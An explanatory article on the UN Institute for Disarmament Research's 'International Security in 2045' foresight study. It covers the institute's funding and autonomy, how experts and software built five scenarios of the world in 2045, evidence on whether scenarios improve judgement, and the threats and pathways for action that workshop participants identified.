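# UNIDIR's foresight work and the "International Security in 2045" report

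## UNIDIR and why it studied the world of 2045

"International Security in 2045" is a study of possible futures by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a research institute in Geneva. Its researchers and a group of experts wrote five stories about the world in 2045, when the UN turns 100. They showed the stories to diplomats, UN staff, academics and people from companies and civil society, and asked them what in each world could threaten arms control and disarmament, and what governments and others could do about it today. Sarah Grand-Clément, a researcher at the institute, wrote two publications on the work. The main report, *International Security in 2045: Exploring Futures for Peace, Security and Disarmament* (2023), gives the findings. The methodology report, *International Security in 2045: The Methodology Behind the Future Scenarios* (2024), explains the method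 and includes the full text of the stories.

### The institute

France's president proposed the international disarmament research institute that became UNIDIR at a special session of the UN General Assembly in 1978. According to the UN's own history of the institute (United Nations, 1991), UNIDIR was founded in 1980 within the UN's training institute and became autonomous through an Assembly decision in 1982. The Assembly approved its statute on 17 December 1984 by 141 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to the record for *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (UN General Assembly, 1984).

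As an autonomous institute, UNIDIR has its own board of trustees, which issues general directives and reviews the yearly work plan and budget. The UN Secretary-General appoints the director after consulting the board, and Robin Geiss has held the post since April 2021. UNIDIR describes its mission as doing research, giving advice and hosting dialogue between states. It does not negotiate treaties or make rules, so it can only have influence through the people who do. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) gives an example. The institute served as technical adviser to a group of government experts reviewing the UN Register of Conventional Arms, and its research on small, uncrewed armed boats led to a proposal to change what the Register covers.

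UNIDIR's dependence on voluntary funding complicates its autonomy. Its revenue was $12.7 million in 2025, down from $14.3 million the year before, and $786,442 of that, about 6 per cent, came from the UN's regular budget. Almost all the rest was voluntary funding from 44 donors, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The European Union and Germany gave the most, about $2 million each, and Microsoft gave $250,000. Donors tied 44 per cent of their money tightly to particular purposes and another 49 per cent loosely to programmes, leaving 7 per cent for the institute to spend as it saw fit. An institute that is legally free to choose its subjects may still be able to study only those that donors will fund. In its 2024 resolution *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research*, the UN General Assembly called UNIDIR a "stand-alone, autonomous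 institution" but repeated its concern about the near-total reliance on voluntary funds. The director had already gone further in his United Nations report on 2023, when most of the 2045 study took place, describing the decline in untied money as a risk to the institute's autonomy.

### The disarmament machinery

The online course unit *The United Nations Disarmament Machinery* traces the diplomatic term "disarmament machinery" to the same special session of 1978, where it meant three bodies. Grand-Clément uses it more broadly, for the UN forums and processes that deal with disarmament or arms control, whatever the type of weapon. Disarmament and arms control overlap in everyday use, but disarmament aims to remove weapons, while arms control leaves them in place and tries to keep them in legitimate hands, for legitimate uses and in moderate numbers.

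In the General Assembly's First Committee, all member states debate disarmament and adopt resolutions on it. The resolutions are not legally binding, but Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament talks, points out that they can set standards of behaviour and show which subjects states are ready to negotiate. The Disarmament Commission discusses basic concepts and makes recommendations. The Conference on Disarmament, in Geneva, negotiates treaties. The Secretary-General may also appoint a group of governmental experts to study one issue and report to the General Assembly. NTI's *United Nations Groups of Governmental Experts (GGE)* lists such groups, including ones on missiles, verification and the illicit trade in small arms.

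The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, which in practice means a decision passes only if no member objects. Members need consensus on procedure as well as treaties, even to give a committee its mandate, so a single government can prevent talks from starting. The General Assembly approved UNIDIR's statute over one country's opposing vote, which would have been enough to block it in the Conference.

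Members of the Conference on Disarmament finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and have negotiated no treaty since. In their March 2022 decision on the year's work, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026), they acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" over the start of negotiations. In February 2024, a month after UNIDIR launched its study, Secretary-General António Guterres complained about the Conference's "paralysis and deadlock", as Global Issues' *Deadlock over disarmament ‘not acceptable’* (2024) reported. The agenda is also dated, since the items adopted for 2026 include the nuclear arms race, outer space and radiological weapons but do not mention artificial intelligence or cyber operations by name.

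People disagree about whether the rules or the governments are to blame. Tahir Hussain Andrabi of Pakistan, who took over the Conference's presidency in August 2026, defended the rules. According to APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026), he recalled that the same body had negotiated landmark treaties under essentially the same procedures, and compared its members to bus passengers who cannot agree on a destination, which is not the fault of the bus. Grand-Clément lists the "misuse" of consensus among the threats to the UN's work, because a state that withholds its agreement can turn the principle into "a de facto veto". Her complaint is about how states use the rule, so she and Andrabi disagree less than they seem to.

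The record partly supports both views. States adopted a convention on cluster munitions in 2008, the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons in 2017 and a framework on the management of ammunition in 2023, so agreement is clearly possible where enough governments want it. But they reached all four outside the Conference on Disarmament, which suggests that its rules do matter when a few members are unwilling. Consensus has also failed elsewhere, and Grand-Clément cites the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons), a group on lethal autonomous weapons and a 2023 working group on threats in space. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the next review conference also failed to reach consensus.

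### Foresight, and how it differs from forecasting

UNIDIR wanted to get the people who work in these bodies to think further ahead, not to repair the bodies themselves. The institute announced the study in *Road-Mapping the Future of International Peace and Security Starts Today* (2022), where Grand-Clément and her colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli argued that existing disarmament processes have long-term goals but struggle to offer solutions to future threats. They proposed foresight as a remedy.

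Foresight is a set of structured methods for exploring several possible futures and preparing for them, without predicting which will occur. A forecast is a statement about what is likely to happen, such as the next day's weather, and can later be checked against what did happen. Grand-Clément and Persi Paoli note that the future is uncertain even in fields with plentiful data, such as the weather and the stock market, and that geopolitics and human behaviour are even harder to predict. Nobody knows exactly how the different influences will interact, and some of the most important events ("black swans") are highly unpredictable.

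Two foresight methods, horizon scanning and scenarios, come up repeatedly in UNIDIR's work. Horizon scanning is a regular search for early signs of developments, often technical ones, that may matter later. Someone doing this might, for instance, have noticed crewless armed boats while they were still prototypes, well before any government proposed adding them to a register. A scenario is a coherent story about one possible state of the world. Its writers use it to prompt discussion and don't assign it a probability. Horizon scanning typically yields a list of separate signs, whereas a scenario combines many developments, so a reader can ask, for example, what trust between governments would look like in a world where companies had gained power and the climate had worsened.

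UNIDIR's wording changed slightly over time. The 2022 announcement referred to "possible or probable futures". The later reports describe the scenarios as "plausible" and "hypothetical", and the methodology report includes a note that they are for discussion only and do not aim to predict. The later wording is the safer guide. But a scenario that predicts nothing cannot turn out to be wrong, so its value depends on whether it leads people to notice or do something they otherwise would not have.

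The oil company Shell has used scenarios since the 1970s, and they are reputed to have anticipated changes in global energy and their effects on the company. Governments and international bodies, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the UN's programme on HIV/AIDS, later adopted the method.

Within the UN, foresight took hold earlier in development than in security. The UN Development Programme published a foresight manual in 2018 to help developing countries pursue the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members have set themselves for 2030. Grand-Clément found that such methods were rarer in peace and security. Part of the reason is probably that disarmament discussions, as she describes them, mostly concern current issues and react to specific threats, with little room outside set processes to talk about anything broader. The calendar is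 so crowded that meetings sometimes overlap, and small delegations cannot attend them all. The nature of arms negotiations may also explain why a manual was not enough, though this is an inference. Development planners share a set of goals and a date, and can work backwards from them. Diplomats in an arms negotiation often disagree about the goal itself, and a frank discussion of future weapons may expose what their governments intend to build.

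### The occasion

The immediate prompt came from the Secretary-General's office. In 2021 Guterres published "Our Common Agenda", a plan for reviving cooperation among states. It identified 12 areas for joint action, stressed the value of foresight to the UN, and called for a Summit of the Future. Of the 11 policy briefs that followed, "UN 2.0" proposed making foresight a routine skill across the organization, and "A New Agenda for Peace" (2023) dealt with security and urged the UN to adapt to "the threats of tomorrow".

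When UNIDIR announced the project on 16 December 2022, it named "Our Common Agenda" and the coming Summit of the Future. These explain the study better than the brief "A New Agenda for Peace" does. Grand-Clément presents the study as aligned with the brief, and the main report draws on it often. But the brief cannot have been the reason for the study, because Guterres launched it on 20 July 2023, after UNIDIR had finished the scenarios and the workshops. The summit took place in September 2024. During the days of events around it, UNIDIR and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs released a video of three of the five scenarios.

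### What the study set out to do

UNIDIR wanted the project to produce plausible scenarios of the world in 2045 and to examine what each would mean for international security and the UN, particularly for arms control and disarmament. It also wanted to identify "pathways for action", its name for ideas that it offers for discussion and expressly does not call recommendations.

"International security" can mean almost anything, so the team began from the First Committee's remit, which covers disarmament and threats to peace that affect the international community. It then divided the concept into four levels, each of which feeds into the others:

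- Human security is the safety of individuals from military and non-military threats.
- National security is the ability of a state to exercise its sovereignty and protect its people from threats inside and outside its borders.
- Regional security is the safety of the states in a region from existential risks, including their ability to cooperate against them.
- Global security is the safety and resilience of the international system as a whole.

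For example, a drought could affect all four in turn by driving people from their homes, weakening their government, setting neighbours against each other and blocking agreement at the UN.

The team then narrowed the subject to arms control and disarmament at the UN, although Grand-Clément acknowledges that states also cooperate elsewhere. It considered regional problems only for their broad effects and did not examine individual countries. The "threats" in the main report are therefore mostly threats to the UN's work on weapons, such as distrust among member states or their withdrawal from talks. The scenarios are broader than UNIDIR's use of them, and Grand-Clément suggests that others could apply them to peacekeeping, humanitarian aid or organized crime.

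### The team and the timetable

Grand-Clément worked in UNIDIR's conventional arms programme and its Security and Technology Programme. She led the study with Persi Paoli, who headed the Security and Technology Programme and had earlier run the centre for futures and foresight studies at the research organization RAND Europe. Harry Deng, a consultant, was the third member of the project team, and Elia Duran-Smith helped with the interviews.

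The Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Microsoft paid for the work by funding the Security and Technology Programme. Microsoft's funding is relevant because the study covers the influence of private companies on world politics. A donor that funds a whole programme has less influence over any one publication than a donor that commissions it. The main report also has the usual notice that its views are the author's own and not necessarily those of sponsors, which identifies who is responsible for the text but doesn't show how the team chose its questions.

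The work had three stages. From September 2022 to March 2023, the team built the scenarios with a core group of 15 experts, who scored how different developments might influence one another and which of them could occur together. Between April and June 2023, it held five workshops where more than 60 people from UN bodies, member states, universities, civil society and companies discussed the results. The team then conducted 22 interviews to test and refine the pathways for action from the workshops, and also consulted literature and data.

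UNIDIR's suggested citations date the main report to 2023 and the methodology report to 2024, but the institute did not launch the main report until 22 January 2024, at an event in Geneva and online. One line on the event's page, UNIDIR's *Exploring Futures for Peace, Security and Disarmament* (2024), puts the launch in January 2023. This is a misprint, because the workshops had not yet begun then.

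## How experts and software produced five scenarios

The project team built the five scenarios from thousands of small expert judgements. Commercial software used these judgements to group compatible conditions, and the team wrote a story around each group. Grand-Clément divides the work into six steps: recruiting experts, listing factors, shortlisting them, writing projections, scoring the projections for consistency, and forming clusters.

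The 15 core experts took part in most steps, and another seven joined for particular tasks. Besides disarmament and security, the group covered healthcare, emerging technologies, economics, climate and the environment. Each expert needed to give about 28 hours over roughly seven months.

### From 73 factors to 20

A factor is a feature of the world that can change. Factors are worded neutrally, so the list has "social cohesion" rather than "low social cohesion". The team collected factors from trend reports by international organizations, research bodies and companies, added its own ideas, and asked the experts for more at a workshop on 14 September 2022. The final list had 73 factors in eight categories: people and society (19), technology (13), conflict and violence (12), international relations (11), economy (7), environment (4), health (4) and energy (3). The team used the categories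 only to organize the list, not in the analysis.

In November 2022 the experts carried out the influence analysis, in which each of them scored the direct effect of every factor on every other factor. Scores ran from 0 for no impact to 3 for a strong and direct one, and experts left a blank if they were unsure. They scored each pair of factors in both directions, because military spending, for example, may affect social cohesion more than the reverse. With 73 factors, there were 73 × 72 = 5,256 effects to score.

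The team averaged the scores for each pair and rounded the result. But on more than 2,200 pairs, about four in ten, at least one expert gave a 0, for no impact, and another gave a 3, for a strong one. Averaging can hide such disagreement. If half the experts give 0 and half give 3, the average of 1.5 rounds up to 2, a "medium" impact that none of them chose. The team therefore took the 14 pairs with the most even splits to a workshop on 1 December, where the experts explained their reasons and scored the pairs again anonymously. The team settled the other disputed pairs itself, consulting individual experts where it thought this necessary.

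The software then added indirect effects. If food shortages drive migration and migration weakens governments, for example, food shortages also weaken governments. The software sorted the factors by how much they influence the rest of the system and how much it influences them. Grand-Clément calls a factor "active" if it influences the system as a whole, and "passive" if it neither influences other factors nor responds to them. The team looked for candidates among the active factors and those that both influence the system and respond to it. How an active factor turns out changes a story about 2045 much more than how a passive one does.

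The final 20 factors resulted from scores, editing and a vote. The ranking had surprised some experts, and some factors had turned out to be near-duplicates. The discussions also raised the concern that the experts' backgrounds and the study's purpose favoured international relations and conflict over energy and health. The team merged similar factors, which made room for some that had scored lower and left 31. The 14 highest-ranked went straight onto the final list. Each expert could vote for up to seven of the other 17, and six of these were added. After feedback from a workshop, the team later replaced a factor on outer space with a broader one on technology governance and weaponization.

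### From projections to clusters

For each of the 20 factors, the team wrote three to five projections, or mutually exclusive ways the factor could turn out by 2045. Trust in institutions, for instance, could be high, low, or dependent on the institution. The printed list has 76 projections. They were not supposed to describe causes or effects, and the team did not assign them probabilities.

Leaving out probabilities is normal in this kind of work. According to Tetlock and Scoblic's *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021), scenario planners think there are too many possible futures to judge by anything but plausibility, whereas forecasters think they can calculate the odds. UNIDIR's team did not fully follow the first view, because it excluded "wildcards or improbable developments", a rule that also kept out black swans. Excluding something as improbable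 requires a rough judgement of its probability.

In February 2023 the experts scored whether each pair of projections could logically hold at the same time, from 1 (inconsistent) to 5 (highly consistent), with 3 meaning that the two were unrelated. For example, they considered whether most states could prefer multilateral cooperation in a world divided into several spheres of influence. They did not have to judge how likely each combination was. The 76 projections form 2,739 pairs, excluding pairs of projections for the same factor.

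This time the team used the majority score instead of the average. In Grand-Clément's example, one of eight experts gives a pair a 5, five give it a 4 and two give it a 2. The pair gets a 4 if that fits the surrounding scores, and the two experts who saw a partial inconsistency have no effect on the result. The group discussed the 13 most disputed blocks of scores at a workshop on 14 March, and the team again decided the rest. Grand-Clément reports that 190 "fields" needed discussion. Twenty factors can be paired in exactly 190 ways, so the figure may count whole blocks of scores rather than single ones, which leaves the amount of disagreement unclear.

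A complete future combines one projection for each factor. Seven factors have three projections, ten have four and three have five, so there are 3⁷ × 4¹⁰ × 5³, or about 287 billion, possible futures. Each contains 190 pairs of projections to check for consistency. A person checking one future every second would need about 9,000 years, so the team used software.

The software reduced this number in two stages. It first searched for bundles of projections with the highest consistency scores, while making sure that the bundles included a wide variety of projections. It then grouped the most similar bundles into a handful of clusters that differed from one another. Two bundles that differed only in migration and healthcare, for example, would probably end up in the same cluster. Five clusters became scenarios, although Grand-Clément does not explain how the team arrived at that number.

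Because a cluster merges several bundles, a scenario can contain more than one projection for the same factor. In A Modern Utopia, most states become more democratic while others form supranational unions, two outcomes that the printed list treats as alternatives. Other projections appear in no scenario. A world with a single dominant power was one of the four projections for polarity (how power is divided among states), but none of the five scenarios describes one. So Grand-Clément goes too far in writing that the software produces scenarios covering the whole "window of possibilities" that the projections offer.

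### The five worlds

The projections left out causes, so the clusters describe conditions in 2045 but not how the world got there. The writers added the wars, crashes and reforms in the stories rather than deriving them from the experts' scores.

**War and Peace** describes a world split into two ideological blocs. After wars between states in the 2020s and early 2030s, the superpowers avoid fighting each other directly but back opposing sides in small local wars, where each side wants total victory. Trade stays within the blocs. An economic crash in 2032 and high military spending leave little money for research, schools or hospitals, so innovation stalls and countries keep burning fossil fuels. Crop yields fall, new diseases spread from animals to humans, and people turn against their governments.

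In **Waiting for Godot**, states chase short-term gains and fail to deal with global problems, so companies take over as the leading actors in world politics. Most of these companies come from a few countries, and other countries resent this. Governments use cyberattacks and disinformation to support their national champions, which feeds violence inside the countries they target. National health systems work well enough, but states compete for prestige instead of coordinating, and respond to a "COVID-35" pandemic by blaming one another.

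**Paradise Lost** is the darkest scenario. The superpowers fight each other directly, mainly with conventional weapons, and no rules hold states to account. States trade only when they have to, and even staple foods are hard to get. Most governments are authoritarian, and many people have welcomed them because they want peace and stability in any form. Communities divided by war and poverty become hostile to migrants.

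The world of **Fragmented Fault Lines** has several spheres of influence, each with its own laws and institutions. They distrust one another but mostly avoid open war. States try to produce as much as possible at home and share wealth more equally among their own citizens, partly to stop skilled people from leaving. Democracy does well, and people trust their national institutions but have little faith in international ones. The spheres agree on new rules for emerging technologies but still develop weapons that use them.

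**A Modern Utopia** also has several spheres of influence, but they cooperate. A new generation of leaders reforms international institutions after living through pandemics, climate disasters and the crash of 2032. States settle most disputes through diplomacy, trade freely and share the benefits of new technology, including nuclear fusion. Some places that climate change had made uninhabitable are habitable again.

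| Scenario | Power among states | Conflict | Private firms | Government | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War and Peace | Two rival blocs | Frequent, local, mostly low-intensity | Less influence than in the early 2020s | Democracies weakening | Earth less liveable |
| Waiting for Godot | States losing authority | Frequent, local, mostly below the level of armed conflict | Leading role | Democracies weakening | Most places liveable |
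| Paradise Lost | Fragmented, states acting alone | Widespread, high-intensity, mainly between states | Less influence than in the early 2020s | Mostly authoritarian | Earth less liveable |
| Fragmented Fault Lines | Several wary spheres | Few conflicts, mostly below the level of armed conflict | Strong influence | Mostly democratic | Most places liveable |
| A Modern Utopia | Several cooperating spheres | Rare and local | Similar to the early 2020s | Mostly democratic | More places liveable |

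The invented histories are the weakest part of the scenarios. The same crash of 2032 contributes to ruin in War and Peace and to reform in A Modern Utopia, and nothing in the scoring explains the difference. The reforming generation in A Modern Utopia was born in the 2010s and early 2020s, so its oldest members would be 35 in 2045, yet the change they led supposedly began more than a decade earlier. Scoring for consistency could not have revealed these problems, because the experts scored only the end states, not the routes to them. This matters less for discussing life in such a world than for discussing how to reach or avoid it, which was also part of UNIDIR's purpose.

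### Limits of the scoring

The scores depend on which experts gave them. According to the methodology report, 13 of the 22 experts came from the UN's Western European and Others group, four from Asia-Pacific states, three from Eastern Europe, and one each from Africa and from Latin America and the Caribbean. UNIDIR chose them for their knowledge, not to represent regions, but many of the questions concerned matters on which governments in different regions disagree, such as what a rules-based order requires or whether companies have too much power. Grand-Clément expects that different experts using the same material would produce different scenarios.

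The group also included the three members of the project team and other UNIDIR staff. In the main report, Grand-Clément describes the outsiders as having expertise outside disarmament, so much of the disarmament knowledge seems to have come from within UNIDIR. The project team drafted the projections, scored alongside everyone else and then settled most of the disputes. In the influence analysis, the whole group debated only 14 of more than 2,200 pairs with the widest possible disagreement. This was probably unavoidable with so many pairs, but it means the result depends more on the team than readers might assume from the number of experts.

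The experts also had little time for each judgement. The two rounds of scoring involved almost 8,000 pairs. Even if an expert had spent all 28 hours on scoring and none in workshops, they would have had less than 13 seconds per pair. Experts could leave pairs blank, which would have left more time for the others but meant that some scores were based on fewer opinions.

Current events probably influenced the choices too. Grand-Clément acknowledges that the experts worked as the COVID-19 pandemic was ending, and that this may explain why healthcare made the shortlist when it might not have before the pandemic. Choosing factors based on a single year's news is a weakness in a study that aims to look more than 20 years ahead.

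The three projections printed for "commitment to a rules-based order" are identical to those for "nature of inter-State relationships". This looks like an editing mistake, since the stories treat the two factors separately. The rules-based order has weakened in War and Peace, collapsed in Paradise Lost and become "foundational" in A Modern Utopia. Without the original projections, this part of the process cannot be reproduced from the published material. If there were originally more or fewer than three, the totals of 76 projections and 287 billion futures would also change.

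Grand-Clément responds to concerns about bias by saying that the group was large and varied and that the process gave every view equal weight. Equal weighting prevents one outspoken expert from dominating an average, but it cannot correct for who is in the group or for the team's final say over disputed scores. Her better answer is that UNIDIR published the factors, projections and stories for others to reuse. A group in Nairobi or Brasília could score the same projections and see whether similar worlds emerged. But the methodology report does not include the full tables of scores, so outsiders can repeat the exercise without being able to check the original.

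### Do scenarios improve judgement?

Research on whether scenarios help the people who use them is mixed. The best-known warning comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tracked experts' political forecasts for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, he asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, explains that their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 1. When Tetlock split the question into detailed scenarios involving election results, referendums, economic downturns and levels of hostility, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, although the total for mutually exclusive outcomes cannot exceed 1.

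The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Their probabilities added up to 2.09. Foxes were normally better forecasters than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, but when foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 1 again, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. According to Econlib (2006), the exercise, which Tetlock also tried with the future of Japan's economy, led people to raise their estimates for events that did not happen. When a vivid story makes one path easy to imagine, people find it hard to keep the alternatives in mind.

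UNIDIR's experts could not make this mistake because they gave no probabilities. But readers could still think a scenario was likely because it was memorable. UNIDIR at least asked workshop participants what they expected before showing them the scenarios, so the scenarios cannot have distorted those answers.

The same tendency may be useful when people are too sure of themselves. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), the management scholar Paul Schoemaker reported four experiments, two on people's confidence and two on whether their beliefs were coherent. He concluded that scenarios work by using one bias to counter another. People tend to find a detailed combination of events more believable than they should, and this can reduce their excessive confidence in a single forecast. The business students in his study gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios. But in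 a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology undergraduates who read scenarios became more confident than a control group. The two results are hard to compare because Schoemaker's study had no control group and his students knew more about the subjects they were forecasting.

Students are also poor substitutes for diplomats. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied a setting closer to UNIDIR's. In one-day workshops for US transport agencies, company executives, planners and other experts judged investments such as ports and rail lines over a 30-year horizon. Each expert first worked through one scenario and then heard about the others. In one workshop, 198 of 285 judgements changed, but average confidence only rose from 0.811 to 0.814. Judgements that changed after a single scenario tended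 to follow it. Of the changed judgements on investments that were useful in that scenario, 63 per cent became more favourable, and of those on investments that were wasteful in it, 69 per cent became less favourable. In another workshop, experts chose the least flexible option 65 per cent of the time before seeing several scenarios and 50 per cent of the time afterwards.

The workshops had no control group, so discussion with colleagues may account for some of the change. Still, seeing several futures seems to make people more willing to keep their options open, which would be valuable in designing arms control agreements. But people who work through only Paradise Lost may favour quite different measures from those who work through only A Modern Utopia.

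Better evidence on accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament that randomly assigned people to different kinds of training. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) gave some participants about 45 minutes of scenario training, in which they learned to consider more possible futures and to avoid assigning probabilities that add up to more than 1. Over the following year, these participants forecast more accurately than people with no training. Training in probability, which covered how often similar events had happened before, improved accuracy even more. The result suggests that people can learn to avoid the error that Tetlock, one of the researchers, had found in his earlier experiment. However, the tournament's questions stayed open for only 102 days on average, and nobody can score a judgement about 2045 for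 almost two decades.

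## What participants expected, feared and proposed

Before the workshops, UNIDIR's project team sent a questionnaire to everyone who had registered, without telling them anything about the scenarios. Respondents rated how closely each of the projections that make up the scenarios resembled the present, the future they expected and the future they wanted. The team then combined the ratings for each scenario's projections. Grand-Clément reports the results of the 34 completed questionnaires as match percentages.

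| Scenario | Present | Expected future | Desired future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for Godot | 71 | 66 | 32 |
| Paradise Lost | 59 | 61 | 2 |
| A Modern Utopia | 34 | 23 | 95 |
| War and Peace | 73 | 70 | 15 |
| Fragmented Fault Lines | 74 | 65 | 48 |

The percentages measure how closely each scenario matches respondents' answers, not how probable it is. The five percentages for the expected future add up to 285, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures cannot add up to more than 100. Several scenarios can score highly at once because they share features, such as the weakening of democracy in both Waiting for Godot and War and Peace. Respondents also never judged a whole scenario. Someone who thinks weaker democracies, rival blocs and a less liveable planet are each likely may still doubt that all three will occur together.

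Grand-Clément writes that respondents saw War and Peace as closest to both the present and the future they expected. It did score highest for the expected future, but Fragmented Fault Lines scored one point higher for the present. She also describes Paradise Lost as scoring highly as an expected future, although only A Modern Utopia scored lower. With 34 respondents, differences of a few points mean little. The safer conclusion is that respondents found every world except A Modern Utopia fairly close to both the present and the future they expected.

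The gap between hopes and expectations is much clearer. A Modern Utopia scored 95 as a desired future and 23 as an expected one, while Paradise Lost scored 2 and 61. Respondents also seemed pessimistic about how the world would change. The two most desired worlds, A Modern Utopia and Fragmented Fault Lines, had the largest falls between the present and the expected future, of 11 and 9 points. Paradise Lost was the only world they thought the future would resemble more than the present does, and only by two points.

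These views come from a small group, mostly UN staff. About 62 per cent of respondents (about 21 people) worked for the UN, and 24 per cent (about eight) represented member states. The other five came from universities, the public sector and companies. Four of the state representatives came from the Asia-Pacific group, two from Western European and other states, and one each from Eastern Europe and from Latin America and the Caribbean. No representative of an African state replied. The answers can show what some UN staff and diplomats thought in spring 2023, but not what governments in general expect.

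### Which worlds would last

The five workshops followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Participants discussed whether each scenario would last or was a stage on the way to something else. These discussions addressed how one scenario might turn into another, which the experts' scoring had left out.

Participants saw Waiting for Godot as a transitional phase that could come before Paradise Lost. In that scenario, countries that are home to powerful companies would form an elite, and the rest would have reason to work together to stay relevant. War and Peace reminded participants of the Cold War, and they thought conditions would have to get worse, perhaps as bad as in Paradise Lost, before they could improve. They disagreed about whether two blocs would make global problems easier or harder to manage. Paradise Lost seemed unsustainable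 but difficult to escape, and some feared that a state might use weapons of mass destruction to end the cycle of conflict. Participants also disagreed about whether Fragmented Fault Lines was stable.

"War and Peace" and "Waiting for Godot" received respondents' two highest scores for the expected future, and they were also the worlds that workshop participants thought could lead to the worst outcome. This overlap is suggestive at best, because the workshop summaries do not include how many people held each view.

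Participants thought even A Modern Utopia would be unstable. Good government cannot prevent every outside shock, and a few states or groups might try to wreck the arrangement. People might also forget the horrors that had led to the reforms and do less to prevent new ones. "Utopia has an expiry date," one participant said. Maintaining such a world would take considerable money and effort, and the UN would need a larger role than it has now.

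Participants thought the worst outcome would be a world with no UN, or one where the UN was a mere figurehead. They argued that the UN gives states a neutral place to negotiate, and that after a global disaster it can bring them all together to learn from what happened. Both arguments are sensible, but people who work for or with the UN are especially likely to make them. Grand-Clément acknowledges that the selection of participants was biased towards people familiar with the UN, and that this explains why the discussions focused on it so much.

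### The threats

Grand-Clément grouped participants' fears into 18 threats under seven themes. The order does not indicate importance. The last column of the table gives the number of pathways for action she lists for the threats in each theme.

| Theme | Threats | Pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Future and relevance of the UN | Unequal power in decision-making; states withdrawing from multilateral work; crises coming faster than the UN can handle; over-politicization; divisions between states; weakening of states | 15 |
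| Trust | Low trust between states; low trust in the UN | 2 |
| Disarmament machinery | Weak responses to non-compliance; arms build-up; weak rules-based order | 21 |
| Non-state actors | Tension between the roles of companies and states; diverging interests of companies and states; exclusion of civil society and similar groups | 13 |
| Regional bodies | Too little use of regional and subregional organizations | 4 |
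| Technology | Balancing regulation with innovation; access to and control of technology | 6 |
| Non-traditional threats | Poor preparation for dangers such as pandemics and climate change | 6 |

Withdrawal from multilateral work can lead to more withdrawal. A government that sees no use in the UN's disarmament processes stops investing in them. The UN then has less money and can do less, which damages its reputation and gives other governments a reason to lose interest too.

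Weak responses to non-compliance have a similar effect. When states break an agreement without consequences, others see that they could do the same, and states that comply gain little by comparison. Compliance is also hard to verify, so governments may come to distrust even states that follow the rules.

Distrust of this kind helps to explain the third threat, building up arms to bolster security. Grand-Clément mostly describes it as a mindset in which more weapons mean more safety. She objects that large stocks of weapons can spread or fall into the wrong hands, and that building up arms to deter an enemy can make relations less stable. But a government facing a well-armed rival may have good reason to think that disarming unilaterally would leave it less safe, even if both would be safer with fewer weapons. She partly recognizes this in her list of pathways, where she names distrust and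 secrecy as key drivers of arms build-ups.

Participants were also concerned about companies taking over roles that belonged to states, in areas including healthcare, education and the military. Grand-Clément gives the example of Starlink, the satellite internet service that a private company provided to Ukraine during the war. States built the multilateral system for themselves, and companies do not have the same duty to implement international law. Companies also answer to shareholders, so they may care less than governments about the safety of individuals. Participants still wanted companies involved in the discussions, but were unsure how to include them without weakening the role of states, or who would be accountable for decisions that companies influenced. Some expected resistance from governments that see powerful foreign companies as a tool of economic colonialism.

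Grand-Clément thinks that participants might not have reached the same insights about these threats without the scenarios, because people tend to rely on knowledge of the past or fixate on current issues. The list gives this claim little support, since most of the threats already exist. She also notes that many of them appear in the Secretary-General's "A New Agenda for Peace", which took a different approach. She thinks this overlap shows that the problems are fundamental, but it equally suggests that people can find them without scenarios. UNIDIR could have tested the claim by asking a comparison group to discuss future threats without reading the scenarios.

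In response to the scenarios, no participant mentioned the lack of funding for the UN's work on peace and disarmament, or the threat from non-state armed groups. Grand-Clément points out both omissions and adds that they do not mean these threats are unimportant.

### The pathways for action

After the workshops, the team interviewed 22 people from the UN, regional organizations, governments, research, civil society and companies. At least five of them had also belonged to the expert group that helped build the scenarios, so the interviews were only partly an outside check.

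The workshops and interviews produced 67 pathways for action. One of the boldest would have a majority of all member states in the General Assembly decide on sanctions, instead of the Security Council. The argument is that some regions have little representation on the Council, so states do not always regard its sanctions as impartial. But the UN Charter gives the Council the power to impose binding sanctions, and amending the Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members. Any of these five states, which have the most to lose from the change, could therefore block it.

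Another pathway would let states vote by majority when they cannot reach consensus, or let them abstain without blocking an otherwise unanimous decision. Either change would address the deadlock in the Conference on Disarmament, but its members would need consensus to adopt it. A major military power could also refuse to join a treaty that other states adopted over its objections by majority vote.

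A third idea was to make economies less dependent on arms production, which governments could do without any agreement at the UN. They could retrain workers, help them move to industries that need similar skills and find new uses for the equipment. This would require cooperation from arms manufacturers and would not address the security reasons for buying weapons, though it might weaken one domestic argument for continuing to make them.

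Many of the other pathways are vaguer. The only one for reducing over-politicization is for UN bodies to remain impartial, which mostly restates the aim, although it includes a suggestion that a transparent body could check allegations of bias. Some ideas also conflict. One pathway includes punishment for long-standing or severe non-compliance, while another favours talks with regional actors over punitive action in times of crisis. Participants feared a UN without influence, but one suggestion is for the UN to take a more passive role and leave more arms control work to regional and non-governmental organizations.

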